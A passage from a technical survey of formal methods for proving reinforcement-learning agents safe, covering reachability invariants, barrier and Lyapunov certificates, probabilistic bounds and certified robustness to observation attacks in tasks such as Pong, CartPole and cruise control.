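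Bacci and Parker prove that the real chance of losing within the chosen number of steps is never higher than the calculated one. This is because the program in step 4 assumes the worst case at every step of the game, both for where the agent is within a region and for the exact probabilities, and the real policy is one of the cases it covers.

They tested the method on three tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. In the first, an agent hits a ball with a paddle to keep it bouncing. In the second, a car must avoid hitting the car ahead. In the third, an agent balances a pole. The table shows the range of upper bounds from different ways of forming the regions.

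| Task | Steps covered | Highest bound | Lowest bound | Time for the lowest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small set of starts | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 minute |
| Bouncing ball, large set of starts | 20 | 0.63 | 0 | 33 minutes |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.62 | 0.031 | 152 minutes |
| Pole balancing | 6 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 69 minutes |

For the large set of starts, the bound is either 0.63 or 0 depending on the regions used, although the ball and the agent are the same in both cases. The agent never lets the ball stop within 20 steps, so a bound of 0.63 does not mean that the agent is likely to fail.

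Rectangular regions, which limit height and speed separately, gave the higher bound. The lower bound came from octagonal regions, which can also limit the sum or difference of two quantities, such as the distance between ball and paddle in the five-column proof.

The bounds cover only short periods. Bacci and Parker allowed three hours per calculation, and the step counts in the table are typically the largest they could manage in that time. A bound of 3.1% over seven steps is also far too weak a guarantee for a real car.

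### Models that come from data

These calculations assume that researchers know the rules of the environment. If they don't, they can estimate the probabilities from samples, but the resulting model may be wrong.

*On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to cross a 6 × 6 grid while a second agent learned to collide with it. The researchers built a Markov chain from the first agent's behavior over 100 games and used a model checker to calculate its chance of reaching the goal. The calculation is exact for that chain, but the chain reflects games against only one opponent. A different opponent could lead the agent into situations that never came up in those games, so the result is not a guarantee against every opponent.

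Other methods account for sampling error explicitly. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) estimates a range for each probability in the model and finds a policy that works for every value in those ranges. The policy succeeds with at least a stated probability unless the samples were misleading, which has a probability of at most β.

*DARSY* (2026), a tool for problems of this kind, divides β among the ranges so that the chance of any of them being wrong is at most β. With 10,000 ranges and an overall β of 5%, each range can have only a 0.0005% chance of being wrong. At this stricter level, the upper limit for an event that never happens in *n* samples is about 12/*n* instead of 3/*n*, so the tool would need about four times as many samples for the same precision.

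### Small risks in long play

A small chance of losing can become a large one if the agent plays for long enough. If each round carries a risk *p*, regardless of what happened before, the chance of at least one loss in *n* rounds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a risk of one in a million per round:

| Rounds | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
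| 5,000,000 | 99.3% |

At one round per second, a million rounds take less than 12 days. To keep the total risk over those rounds to 1%, the risk per round must be about one in 100 million. Establishing a risk that low by testing would take about 300 million rounds without a loss.

Choosing actions at random can also make a safe policy unsafe. Gross and Spieker trained a network for a simplified version of Crazy Climber, an Atari game in which the player climbs a wall and avoids falling objects. The agent's chance of ever being hit was 0 when it always took the action to which the network gave the highest probability, but 1 when it chose at random according to the network's probabilities. This is probably because the network gave bad moves a small probability, and with no time limit the agent eventually made one at the wrong moment.

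Risk does not build up in the toy Pong proof, because the risk during each fall of the ball is exactly zero. A small positive bound is much less useful. If the cruise control bound, a risk of at most 3.1% over seven steps, applied again to each new block of seven steps, the bound after 700 steps would be about 96%.

Some tasks have a goal where the danger ends, so unlimited play does not always lead to certain failure. For such tasks, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a certificate, which is a function that gives each state a number. The number is at most 1 at the start and at least β in every unsafe state, and on average it does not rise as the agent moves. It behaves somewhat like the bankroll of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays games that are not in their favor. The gambler has at most a 1/β chance of ever reaching β dollars, and the agent likewise has at most a 1/β chance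 of ever becoming unsafe. If the agent also makes steady progress toward the goal, it gets there safely with a probability of at least 1 − 1/β. For β = 1,000, that is 99.9%, with no limit on the number of steps. As *VeRecycle* (2025) notes, such functions are hard to work out by hand when the policy is a neural network, so researchers often train a second network to find one.

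## Proving that the neural network itself stays safe without a time limit

A safety proof can cover a fixed number of steps or play of any length. In the version of CartPole that Bastani and colleagues used, the agent had to drive the cart to the right while keeping the pole upright. Their proof covers only ten steps, or a fifth of a second at CartPole's usual rate of 50 steps per second.

The toy Pong proof has no time limit, but both proofs are about the trees, not the networks they copied. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) proved that some small trained networks themselves keep their systems safe for an unlimited time.

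### How far limited proofs reach

Proofs with a fixed horizon are still common because they are easier to obtain. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train networks so that a verifier can prove them safe for as many steps as possible. For each step, the verifier computes a box that contains every reachable state, and these boxes become looser as the number of steps grows. They therefore train in stages, first for one safe step, then for two, and so on, with a penalty whenever a box overlaps the unsafe states. If some starting states still fail the check, they train further networks for those states and choose between the networks at the start of each run.

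| Task | State variables | Steps proved safe | Best result among five earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 |

In lane following, the agents from all five earlier methods stayed safe for 500 steps from at least 99.9% of 10 million sampled starts, but the verifier could prove safety from every start for at most 8 steps. The agents of Wu and colleagues had no failures in the same tests. This safety came with a lower average reward in lane following, 214 compared with 383 for the best earlier method. The loss was much smaller on the other tasks, and there was none in vehicle avoidance.

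Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is clearly weaker than an invariant. They chose it because invariants had been extremely hard to find for all but the simplest dynamics.

### Following the states until nothing new appears

Bacci and colleagues also follow sets of states through the closed loop, but their procedure can end with a proof for all time:

1. Let X₀ be the set of starting states.
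2. Compute a set X₁ that contains every state the loop can reach in one step from X₀, then a set X₂ that contains every state it can reach in one step from X₁, and so on.
3. If any of these sets contains a losing state, stop without a verdict.
4. If the newest set lies entirely inside the union of the earlier ones, stop. The agent never loses.

Suppose X₅ lies inside the union of X₀ to X₄. A state in X₀, X₁, X₂ or X₃ leads to a state in the following set, and a state in X₄ leads to one in X₅, which is inside the union. The loop therefore never leaves the union, so the union is an invariant. It contains no losing state, as shown in step 3.

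The procedure may also run forever, even if the agent is safe. Suppose the state is a single number *x*, and each step halves it and then adds a disturbance of at most 1 in either direction. From the starting range −3 to 3, the next range is −2.5 to 2.5, which lies inside the first, so the procedure stops at once. From the smaller range −1 to 1, the next ranges end at 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. They never pass 2, but each is larger than the last, so the procedure never stops.

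A looser enclosure solves this problem. If the program rounds each range outward to whole numbers, −1 to 1 is followed by −2 to 2, and then by −2 to 2 again. The enclosure must therefore be loose enough that later steps eventually add no new states, while still excluding the losing states.

### Computing the next set

Bacci and colleagues enclose the reachable states in polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces. Before the calculation, a person chooses a list of directions that the faces may point in, called the template. Rectangles and octagons, for example, come from different templates.

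For each direction, the program has to find how far the next states can extend. It takes one polyhedron and one action at a time and solves an optimization problem to find which state in the polyhedron, among those where the network picks that action, leads to the next state farthest in that direction. The network picks the action with the highest output, a condition that can be written as a set of linear inequalities between the outputs.

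The on-off units need one more device. Let *s* be the weighted sum that enters a unit and *z* = max(0, *s*) the unit's output. The program adds a switch *b*, which must be 0 or 1, and a number *M* larger than any value the unit can take:

0 ≤ *z* − *s* ≤ *M*·*b* and 0 ≤ *z* ≤ *M*·(1 − *b*).

When *b* = 0, the first condition forces *z* to equal *s*, so the unit is on, and when *b* = 1, the second condition forces *z* to be 0, so the unit is off. The problem is now linear apart from the switches, so standard mixed-integer linear programming software can find the exact maximum. A network with two layers of 64 units needs 128 switches, one for each unit.

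This treatment of the network is exact. The over-approximation comes from fitting a polyhedron of a fixed shape around the next states and, in tasks like CartPole, from the dynamics. CartPole's equations are nonlinear, so the program divides the relevant states into small boxes and calculates a range of possible results for each box. These ranges contain the true result, whereas the linear model that Bastani and colleagues used only approximates it.

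### Why cruise control needs its own template

In the cruise-control task, the agent drives behind a car that moves at a constant 28 meters per second. Ten times per second, the agent chooses to accelerate or brake at 1 meter per second squared. It loses if the distance between the cars falls to zero. An agent that always brakes would avoid a crash but fall further and further behind, so one of the two reward schemes also penalizes the agent for straying from a set distance.

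Boxes are too coarse for this task because a box gives a separate range for each car's position. Suppose the front car is between 300 and 340 meters along the road, the agent's car is between 280 and 330, and the cars are always at least 10 meters apart. The box still includes the case where the front car is at 300 and the agent's car is at 330, which is a crash, so the procedure stops without determining whether the agent is safe.

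Octagons can also limit the difference between the two cars' positions, so they avoid the false crash. However, they still limit each position on its own. The front car moves 2.8 meters forward at every step, so each new octagon lies further along the road than the earlier ones and never fits inside them.

Bacci and colleagues therefore designed a template for the task. It bounds the agent's acceleration, the front car's speed, the difference in speed and the distance between the cars, but neither car's position. The resulting polyhedra extend indefinitely along the road. The same pair of cars at kilometer 1 and at kilometer 50 counts as the same situation, so the sets can close.

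Choosing the template depends on human insight into the task. The distance between the cars has the same role as the distance between the ball and the paddle in the five-column game.

### Which agents passed

Bacci and colleagues trained 39 agents on three tasks. In the bouncing-ball task, the ball loses a tenth of its speed at each bounce, and the agent has to keep it bouncing by hitting it downward. The agents for this task had two layers of 32 units, and the others had two layers of 64. Training ended when an agent's average reward was close to the maximum, for example 7,950 out of 8,000 in CartPole, or when it reached a limit of 5 or 20 million steps. Each proof attempt had a time limit of 300 seconds. The last two columns are averages over the successful attempts.

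| Task | State variables | Shape | Agents proved safe | Step at which the sets closed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 | Boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | 2 | Octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | 6 | Template | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | 6 | Template | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| CartPole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 | Template | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
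| CartPole, steps of 0.02 s | 4 | Template | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

The CartPole proofs start from the same small range as the ten-step proof and show that the pole never tilts past 12 degrees. As in cruise control, the template ignores position, so the proofs don't limit how far the cart can roll. In the standard game, the agent also loses if the cart leaves the track.

An agent without a proof may still be safe, and only a counterexample would show that it is unsafe. The program may have run out of time, the sets may have kept growing, or a set may have touched a losing state that the real loop never reaches. With sensor errors, Bacci and colleagues could prove 5 of the 22 cruise-control agents safe. They write that only a few agents remained safe, which is a stronger claim than their results support. An error of 0.05 means 5 centimeters in the distance between the cars and 5 centimeters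 per second in speed, and some of the other 17 agents may well tolerate that.

The paper's cruise-control figures also allow starts from which a crash is unavoidable. The cars may begin as little as 30 meters apart, with the agent driving at 36 meters per second. Braking to the front car's speed of 28 takes 8 seconds, and in that time the agent closes in by an average of 4 meters per second, or 32 meters in all. No sound method could prove any agent safe from those starts, so the experiments presumably used a smaller starting set or stronger brakes than the paper gives. The starting set for toy Pong has a similar problem with the paddle's speed.

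### Networks with memory

The agents discussed so far choose each action from the current observation alone. A recurrent network also keeps a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. An invariant for such an agent has to cover the memory as well as the state of the game. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents two ways to search for such invariants.

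One search works forward from the starting states until it finds no new states, like the procedure of Bacci and colleagues. The other starts from all possible states, including those the agent could never reach, and follows them for several steps. If every state reached in exactly, say, three steps is safe, then only the earlier steps from the real starting states still need checking.

Hosseini and colleagues tried to prove that three recurrent networks keep the pole in CartPole within a given angle forever, starting with the pole vertical and the cart in the center. They tested four limits between 4.5 and 18 degrees.

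- For a network with two layers of 16 units, they proved all four claims in 5 to 12 seconds each.
- For a network with one layer of 16 units, they refuted all four in under 3 seconds each.
- For a network with one layer of 32 units, they proved the 4.5-degree claim in 41 seconds, but two of the others, including the one for 18 degrees, reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds.

The successful proof shows that the pole never tilts more than 4.5 degrees, so it also never tilts more than 18. The 18-degree claim is therefore true, although the program reached no verdict on it.

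The successful proofs took less time than some proofs that cover only a limited number of steps. The same program needed 7 to 9 minutes to check how far a simulated lunar lander, controlled by a network with two layers of 32 units, could be tilted at step ten. The tasks are different, but a proof without a time limit can be faster because a limited check adds a new copy of the network to the calculation for every step, while a search for an invariant may succeed after two or three steps.

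These results hold for a simplified CartPole, because Hosseini and colleagues replaced the true equations with piecewise linear ones. The proofs by Bacci and colleagues cover the true equations.

### Barrier certificates

Another approach avoids following the states altogether. Someone proposes a function that gives each state a number, and a program checks a few conditions on that function. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, state the conditions for a barrier certificate B in a simple form:

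- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every losing state x.
- B(*f*(x, π(x))) ≤ λ·B(x) for every state x that is not losing, where λ is a fixed number from 0 to 1.

A run starts with B at or below zero. If B(x) is at or below zero, then λ·B(x) is too, and by the third condition B is also at or below zero at the next state. B therefore never becomes positive, so the run never enters a losing state.

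In the five-column game with drop height 4, let B be the number of columns by which the ball is out of reach. This is the distance between ball and paddle minus the number of moves left, or zero if the paddle can get there in time. B is zero at every start and positive in every losing state. If the agent always chases the ball, a ball within reach stays within reach, so B stays at zero. If the ball is already out of reach, each move reduces both the distance and the number of moves left by one, so B doesn't change. All three conditions therefore hold with λ = 1. The states where B is zero are the 85 states of the invariant from the earlier proof, so the barrier certificate expresses the same invariant in another form.

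The third condition involves one decision and one step of the dynamics, so the verifier needs only one copy of the policy network. The hard part is finding B, which in recent work is usually a second neural network. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues train a network to classify states as inside or outside the invariant. A verifier then checks that this network is a valid certificate.

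Lechner and colleagues study an unusual kind of policy, which draws its coefficients at random, usually from bell curves. A bell curve can produce almost any value, so there is nearly always a small chance of a disastrous action. The researchers find a range of coefficients for which every run is safe, and the policy then discards any draw outside that range.

### Lyapunov functions and the second CartPole proof

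A barrier certificate shows that something bad never happens. A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles down at a target state, such as a pole standing upright and still. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the conditions for such a function V on a region around the target:

- V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.
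- V(*f*(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every state x other than the target.

V behaves like the height of a marble in a bowl with friction. V decreases until the marble rests at the bottom. The states below a given height also form an invariant, because a marble that only moves downhill cannot rise above that height.

Bastani and colleagues used a Lyapunov function for a second CartPole proof, in which the cart no longer had to move right. Their first attempt failed because neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable, although both earned the maximum reward of 200. The reward depends only on the pole staying above a certain height, so an agent can earn all of it while the pole keeps swinging.

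Bastani and colleagues then copied a different teacher, a standard control method that calculates actions from a model of the system to keep it stable. Like the tree in the ten-step proof, the new tree had one test and two leaves, but each leaf calculated the force from the state with a linear formula instead of naming a fixed action. They looked for V among bowl-shaped quadratic functions. To verify the conditions, they used sum-of-squares optimization, which shows that an expression is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares.

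The calculation took 3.9 seconds and showed that the tree brings the pole to rest from any state in which all four quantities are within 0.03 of zero. Unlike the ten-step proof, this one has no time limit, but it covers a smaller range of starting states. It also relies on an approximation of the dynamics, in this case a polynomial of degree five.

### Training a certificate on its own counterexamples

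Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two ideas to show that an agent reaches its goal and stays safe on the way. Their function V has to meet three conditions, where α is greater than β and ε is greater than zero:

- V(x) ≤ β for every starting state x.
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x.
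- V(x) − V(*f*(x, π(x))) ≥ ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.

V starts at β or lower and drops by at least ε at every step, so it never reaches α and the agent never becomes unsafe. V also has a lowest possible value, so it cannot keep dropping forever, and the agent must eventually reach the goal. The guarantee ends once the agent reaches the goal. It also puts no useful limit on how long that takes, because Mandal and colleagues chose ε = 0.0000001, so a drop of 1 in V could take 10 million steps.

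They obtain V in a loop:

1. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a first version of the agent.
2. Further training adjusts the agent and V together until the conditions hold at every sampled state.
3. A verifier, Marabou, searches all the states, including those between the samples, for one that violates a condition.
4. If Marabou finds a counterexample, the program adds several points near it to the training data and returns to step 2. If there is none, the proof is complete.

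Adding several nearby points instead of only the counterexample makes training less likely to fix that one point and leave its neighbors wrong. Since step 2 changes the agent, the proof applies to the final version and not to the one that reinforcement learning produced. Bacci and colleagues, by contrast, did not change the trained network.

The test case was a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft that had to dock with another. Its state consisted of two position values and two velocity values, and its speed limit dropped as it got closer. After ordinary training, all but the smallest of seven networks docked the spacecraft in at least 99% of 4,000 test runs. Safety varied far more, and a network with two layers of 32 units kept the spacecraft safe in 5% of runs, while one with two layers of 64 did so in all of them.

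For the proofs, Mandal and colleagues used an agent with two layers of 20 units and a certificate with two layers of 30. With a 12-hour limit, the standard method produced one valid certificate in 25 attempts. The method did better when they fixed V in advance for the goal and unsafe states, so training only had to find values for the other states. This worked for starting positions up to 3 meters from the target in each direction, but not when the limit was 4 or 5 meters.

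To cover more distant starting positions, they divided the task into stages. The first agent docks from nearby. Each later agent starts further out and only has to reach the states from which the previous one is provably safe. A simple rule chooses which agent acts. With five stages, they covered starting positions up to 11 meters away in each direction in a little over 5.7 hours, including training.

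### Faster checks and larger systems

Marabou ran on ordinary processors. Li and colleagues argue that solvers like it scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors, which perform many calculations at once. The verifier in their tutorial, α,β-CROWN, divides the states into boxes and calculates a guaranteed lower bound for the condition in each box. If the bound is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the program splits the box and tries again. It can handle tens of thousands of boxes at the same time.

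A small example shows why splitting helps. The expression *x*² − *x* + 0.3 is at least 0.05 for every *x* between 0 and 1. A program that bounds each term separately finds that *x*² is at least 0 and −*x* is at least −1, so its lower bound for the whole expression is −0.7, which is too low to prove that the expression is positive. If the program divides the range into 32 equal pieces, the bound is positive in every piece, but 16 pieces are too few. Dividing each of four variables this finely would produce 32⁴ boxes, or about a million. α,β-CROWN needs fewer boxes because it uses sloped lines as bounds, which are tighter than constants.

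An annual contest for such verifiers now includes a test of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a task in which programs check a Lyapunov function for a network that flies a drone in two dimensions. To simplify the calculation, the task uses another network in place of the drone's physics, so a successful check proves a result about that network, not about the drone's actual equations.

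Some certificates cover far larger systems. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, obtained them for a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. They rely on a special property of these systems: larger values now never lead to smaller values later. For example, more cars on a road today never mean fewer cars tomorrow. If more cars also never make an unsafe situation safe, the most crowded state in each box is the worst one, so the program can check the extreme cases instead of every state.

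A paddle game doesn't have this property in its usual coordinates. If the ball lands in column 1 while the paddle is in column 2, the agent loses. Increasing the ball's column to 2 turns that loss into a catch. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger one with the required property, but their largest results are for systems that suit the method, none of which is a game-playing agent trained by reinforcement learning.

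A certificate also covers only the unsafe states specified when it was made. If a new obstacle appears in a robot's path, B may be negative there, which violates the second barrier condition. Lv and colleagues repair the certificate in a region around the obstacle, change the policy there only if necessary, and check that the old and new parts fit together at the border. On four tasks with five new obstacles, the repair always worked and took tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. The repaired agents earned 16.2% less reward on average.

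### Proving a rule safe, then checking the network against it

A person and a verifier can also divide the work. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes the method VerSAILLE, which starts with a rule that limits the actions allowed in each state. A theorem prover, KeYmaera X, proves that any agent that always follows the rule stays safe forever. A verifier then checks that the network never picks an action the rule forbids. VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance.

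In the five-column game, the rule could be to choose only moves after which the ball is still within reach. The argument about invariants shows that an agent that follows this rule from height 4 never loses. It is then enough to check that each of the network's decisions follows the rule, without tracking the game through time. Marzari and colleagues consider tools for checking single decisions the most mature in the field. The hard part is now finding the rule and proving it safe, because without that proof, checking the network doesn't show that the agent never loses.

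## Robustness of a single decision and why it is not safety

A policy is locally robust at a state if its action stays the same when its input changes by at most a stated amount. Checking this property of a single decision requires neither a safety rule nor a model of the game. Researchers check it because sensors are never exact and an attacker may tamper with what the agent observes.

Bastani and colleagues call a policy π ε-robust at a state s₀ if

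*π(s) = π(s₀) for every state s in which each quantity differs from its value in s₀ by at most ε.*

Bastani and colleagues chose the robustness formula for Atari Pong mainly because it contains the policy but not the dynamics. They had no model of the real game's dynamics, so they could not write "the agent never loses" as a formula for a solver.

### The distance to the nearest different action

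Since each leaf of a decision tree covers a box of states, the action at s₀ is robust up to the distance from s₀ to the nearest box with a different action.

Suppose a tree with four leaves uses only the horizontal positions of the ball and the paddle. In the current state, the ball is at 9 and the paddle is at 14, so the tree moves the paddle left.

| Leaf | Action | Change needed in ball | Change needed in paddle | Distance |
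|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball at most 12, paddle above 10 | Left | – | – | Current leaf |
| Ball at most 12, paddle at most 10 | Stay | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ball above 12, paddle at most 20 | Right | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ball above 12, paddle above 20 | Stay | 3 | 6 | 6 |

A state is in a box only if both quantities are in range, so its distance to a box is the larger of the two changes needed to enter it. The nearest box with a different action is 3 away. The tree therefore still moves left if each reading is wrong by up to 3, but a slightly larger error in the ball's position can make it move right.

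Bastani and colleagues calculate each distance with a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints. As printed, the program maximizes ε under the condition that some state within ε of s₀ lies in the leaf's box. No maximum exists, because any larger ε also meets the condition, and the distance is actually the minimum ε. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the text beside the formula correctly describes the distance to the closest point and the reported results are finite. The next formula has a similar error, printing "arg min", which would return the nearest leaf, instead of "min", which returns the distance.

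### The Atari Pong check

The teacher network for Atari Pong plays from images, but the tree receives the ball's position and velocity, and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which the acceleration changes). The paper describes these as seven numbers but lists eight.

Bastani and colleagues measured the robustness of their 769-node tree at five random states. The largest safe ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took just under 2.9 seconds. The same calculation took 36 to 40 seconds for the DAgger tree, which has the same perfect score but is about ten times as large.

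They then ran Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, on the same five states. Reluplex can only check whether the action is robust for one given ε, so they ran it four times per state to find the distance to within 0.1. This took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states. For the fifth, Reluplex had not returned an answer after an hour.

Bastani and colleagues trained the network in this comparison separately, on the same short list of numbers. It was not the tree's teacher, so the times compare two kinds of policy, not a network with its own copy. Newer verifiers may also have narrowed the gap. Marzari and colleagues compared programs on robustness checks for small networks, including some trained on CartPole and Lunar Lander. Programs that calculate bounds, such as α,β-CROWN, consistently beat exact solvers as the number of checks grew.

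The values of ε are hard to interpret because the same ε applies to the ball's position and to the paddle's jerk, and an error of 0.5 may be trivial in one but large in the other. The check also doesn't show whether the tree's action was good.

### Robust agents that lose

A policy that always moves left is perfectly robust, because no error in its input can change its action. In the five-column game with drop height 4, it reaches column 1 before every ball lands, so it catches the ball from only 5 of the 25 starting placements.

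The policy that chases the ball never loses this game, but it is much less robust. Suppose the reported columns of the ball and the paddle may each be wrong by one. If the two are two columns apart, they may be reported as level, and the agent would then stay still. Its action is certain to stay the same only if they are at least three columns apart, as in 6 of the 25 placements.

A good policy has to change its action in response to the ball, so it cannot be robust by a fixed amount in every state. When positions vary continuously, small steps connect any state to any other. If the policy were that robust everywhere, its action could not change on any of these steps, so it would take the same action in every state.

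Robustness can still extend a safety result to an agent with imperfect sensors. Suppose a game is deterministic and the agent wins from a certain start when its observations are exact. If its action is ε-robust at every state along that run, then observation errors of up to ε change none of its actions, and it wins in the same way. The argument fails if an error can change even one action.

Without this extra result, a safety proof may hold only if the agent's observations are exact. If a faulty sensor always reports the ball one column too far to the right, the chasing agent can end up beside the ball and miss it. A closed-loop proof can allow for such errors directly, as some of the cruise-control proofs did.

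### One decision or a whole run

Local robustness is what Marzari and colleagues call a step-wise property. To check such a property, a verifier takes the policy, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, and determines whether any input in X leads to an output in Y. Their example is a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. X contains every sensor reading within a small error of this situation, and Y contains the outputs that make the robot drive forward.

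If the robot turns left when its reading is exact, and its action is robust, it never drives forward for any reading in X. The robustness check can then serve as a safety check, but only if a person has already decided that driving forward is dangerous and turning left is not. If there is a wall on the left, the robot could pass the check and crash a few steps later.

A multi-step check can find that crash because it follows the robot through time, but it requires the dynamics or a cautious approximation of them. Standard neural network verifiers can perform the step-wise check, which doesn't require either.

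Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe in the long run. For example, the agent that stays still for the first move of every fall ignores both columns when it makes that move. No error in the columns can change its decision, but that decision can still lose the game.

Some step-wise tools find all the inputs in X that lead to a forbidden action, which helps developers see where a policy needs work. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task called VCAS, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method found 90.8% of the region these inputs form in 12.8 seconds. Only three of the methods in the survey's main comparison are multi-step, and Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for multi-step methods.

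### A guarantee on the total reward

Requiring every action to stay the same can be stricter than necessary. In Pong, the paddle's moves matter far more when the ball is close and approaching than when it is flying away. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) therefore allows individual actions to change and puts a lower bound on the total reward.

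They adapted randomized smoothing, a technique from image classification. Before choosing an action, the agent adds random noise to each observation, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An attacker can also alter the observations, but the total size of the changes is at most B. This size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every number in every observation.

Suppose the agent wins with probability p when there is noise but no attacker. With the attacker, it wins with probability at least

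Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from the standard bell curve is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

The bound works because the noise partly hides the attack. If an attacker shifts the bell curve of noisy observations by much less than its width, the old and new curves mostly overlap. Most noisy observations could then just as well have occurred without an attack, so a very likely win cannot become very unlikely.

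A game complicates this argument because an attacker can watch the play and adapt. Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound still holds. In the worst case, an adaptive attacker does no more damage than one that uses its whole budget to change a single number in the first observation.

The formula gives these guaranteed win rates:

| Win rate with noise but no attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
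|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.3% | 61.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 96.6% | 90.8% | 62.8% | 25.0% |
| 99.97% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 92.4% | 66.7% |

Kumar and colleagues estimated the win rate from 10,000 games. Even if the agent won all 10,000, the formula for records without losses would only show with 95% confidence that the true win rate is at least 99.97%. The last row is therefore about the best result such a test can give. It still allows a loss rate of about 0.8% when B = σ, so this method can't prove that an agent never loses.

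### How small the certified changes are

A budget of σ covers the attacker's changes over the whole game, whereas the noise changes each number by about σ. The Atari agents see images of 84 × 84 pixels, and one round of Pong lasts roughly 100 steps, which makes 705,600 pixel values. If the attacker changes them all equally, the budget allows a change of only σ/840 per pixel. The attacker could instead make a few large changes, such as altering one pixel in one image by σ.

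More noise increases the budget that the formula can cover, but it also makes the game harder to play. The guarantee has other limits:

- It applies to the agent that adds noise, not to the original policy.
- It assumes that the attacker alters what the agent sees but cannot move the real ball or paddle.
- It covers games of limited length that start in the same mix of situations as the test games.

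In return, the method needs no formula for the dynamics, only the ability to play many games.

Kumar and colleagues obtained useful bounds for CartPole and for a version of Pong that ends after one point. In both, the noisy agent was guaranteed to perform better under any permitted attack than an ordinary agent did under one particular attack. When attacked, the noisy agents did much better than their guarantees, but this may only mean that the attack was weak.

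For a full game of Pong, in which the first player to score 21 points wins, the bound was useless. An attack of size σ in each of 25 rounds has a total size of 5σ, because the total is the square root of the summed squares. If the agent wins 99% of its games without an attack, the formula guarantees a win rate of only 0.4% under this one.

The real danger is probably much smaller. The bound allows for games in which one early change affects everything that follows, whereas each round of Pong is almost independent of the previous one. Kumar and colleagues constructed a worst-case game in which the bound is exact, so a better guarantee for Pong would have to use facts about how Pong works.

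### Certifying actions and rewards together

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certified both single actions and total rewards. For a single action, their method averages the network's estimate of future reward over many noisy copies of the observation. It then picks the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible value and 1 the highest. The action stays the same if the total size of the change to that observation is at most

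r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

With values of 0.9 and 0.8, r is 0.22σ, but with values of 0.80 and 0.79 it is only 0.018σ. So the certified change is small when the network gives two actions almost equal values, which is often when the choice matters least. In Pong, r rose and fell in a regular pattern during play.

CROP provides three lower bounds on the total reward. For two of them, the agent adds noise with standard deviation σ at every step, and an attacker may change each observation by up to ε. The first bound is on the average total reward. Over 100 steps, the guaranteed average falls by about 8ε/σ times the range of possible total rewards, so the bound is useless once ε reaches about σ/8, even for an agent with a perfect score.

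The second bound is on a chosen percentile of the reward, such as the median, and is much tighter. If the attacker's changes over the whole game have a total size of σ, the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the reward without an attack.

The third bound comes from a search. At each state, the program lists every action the attacker could cause, follows each one to the end of the game and records the lowest total reward. This multi-step check requires a game without random events. On Pong, it gave bounds above zero only when both the noise and the attacker's changes were small. The agents were much more robust on the Atari game Freeway.

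### Newer reward certificates

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) gets better guarantees from the same test games by bounding the average reward directly, whereas Kumar and colleagues first bounded the chance of exceeding each of a series of reward levels. The improvement was especially large on Freeway, although it shrank as the noise increased. The direct method can also cover an attacker who replaces a limited number of the agent's actions.

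An average can still hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead put a lower bound on

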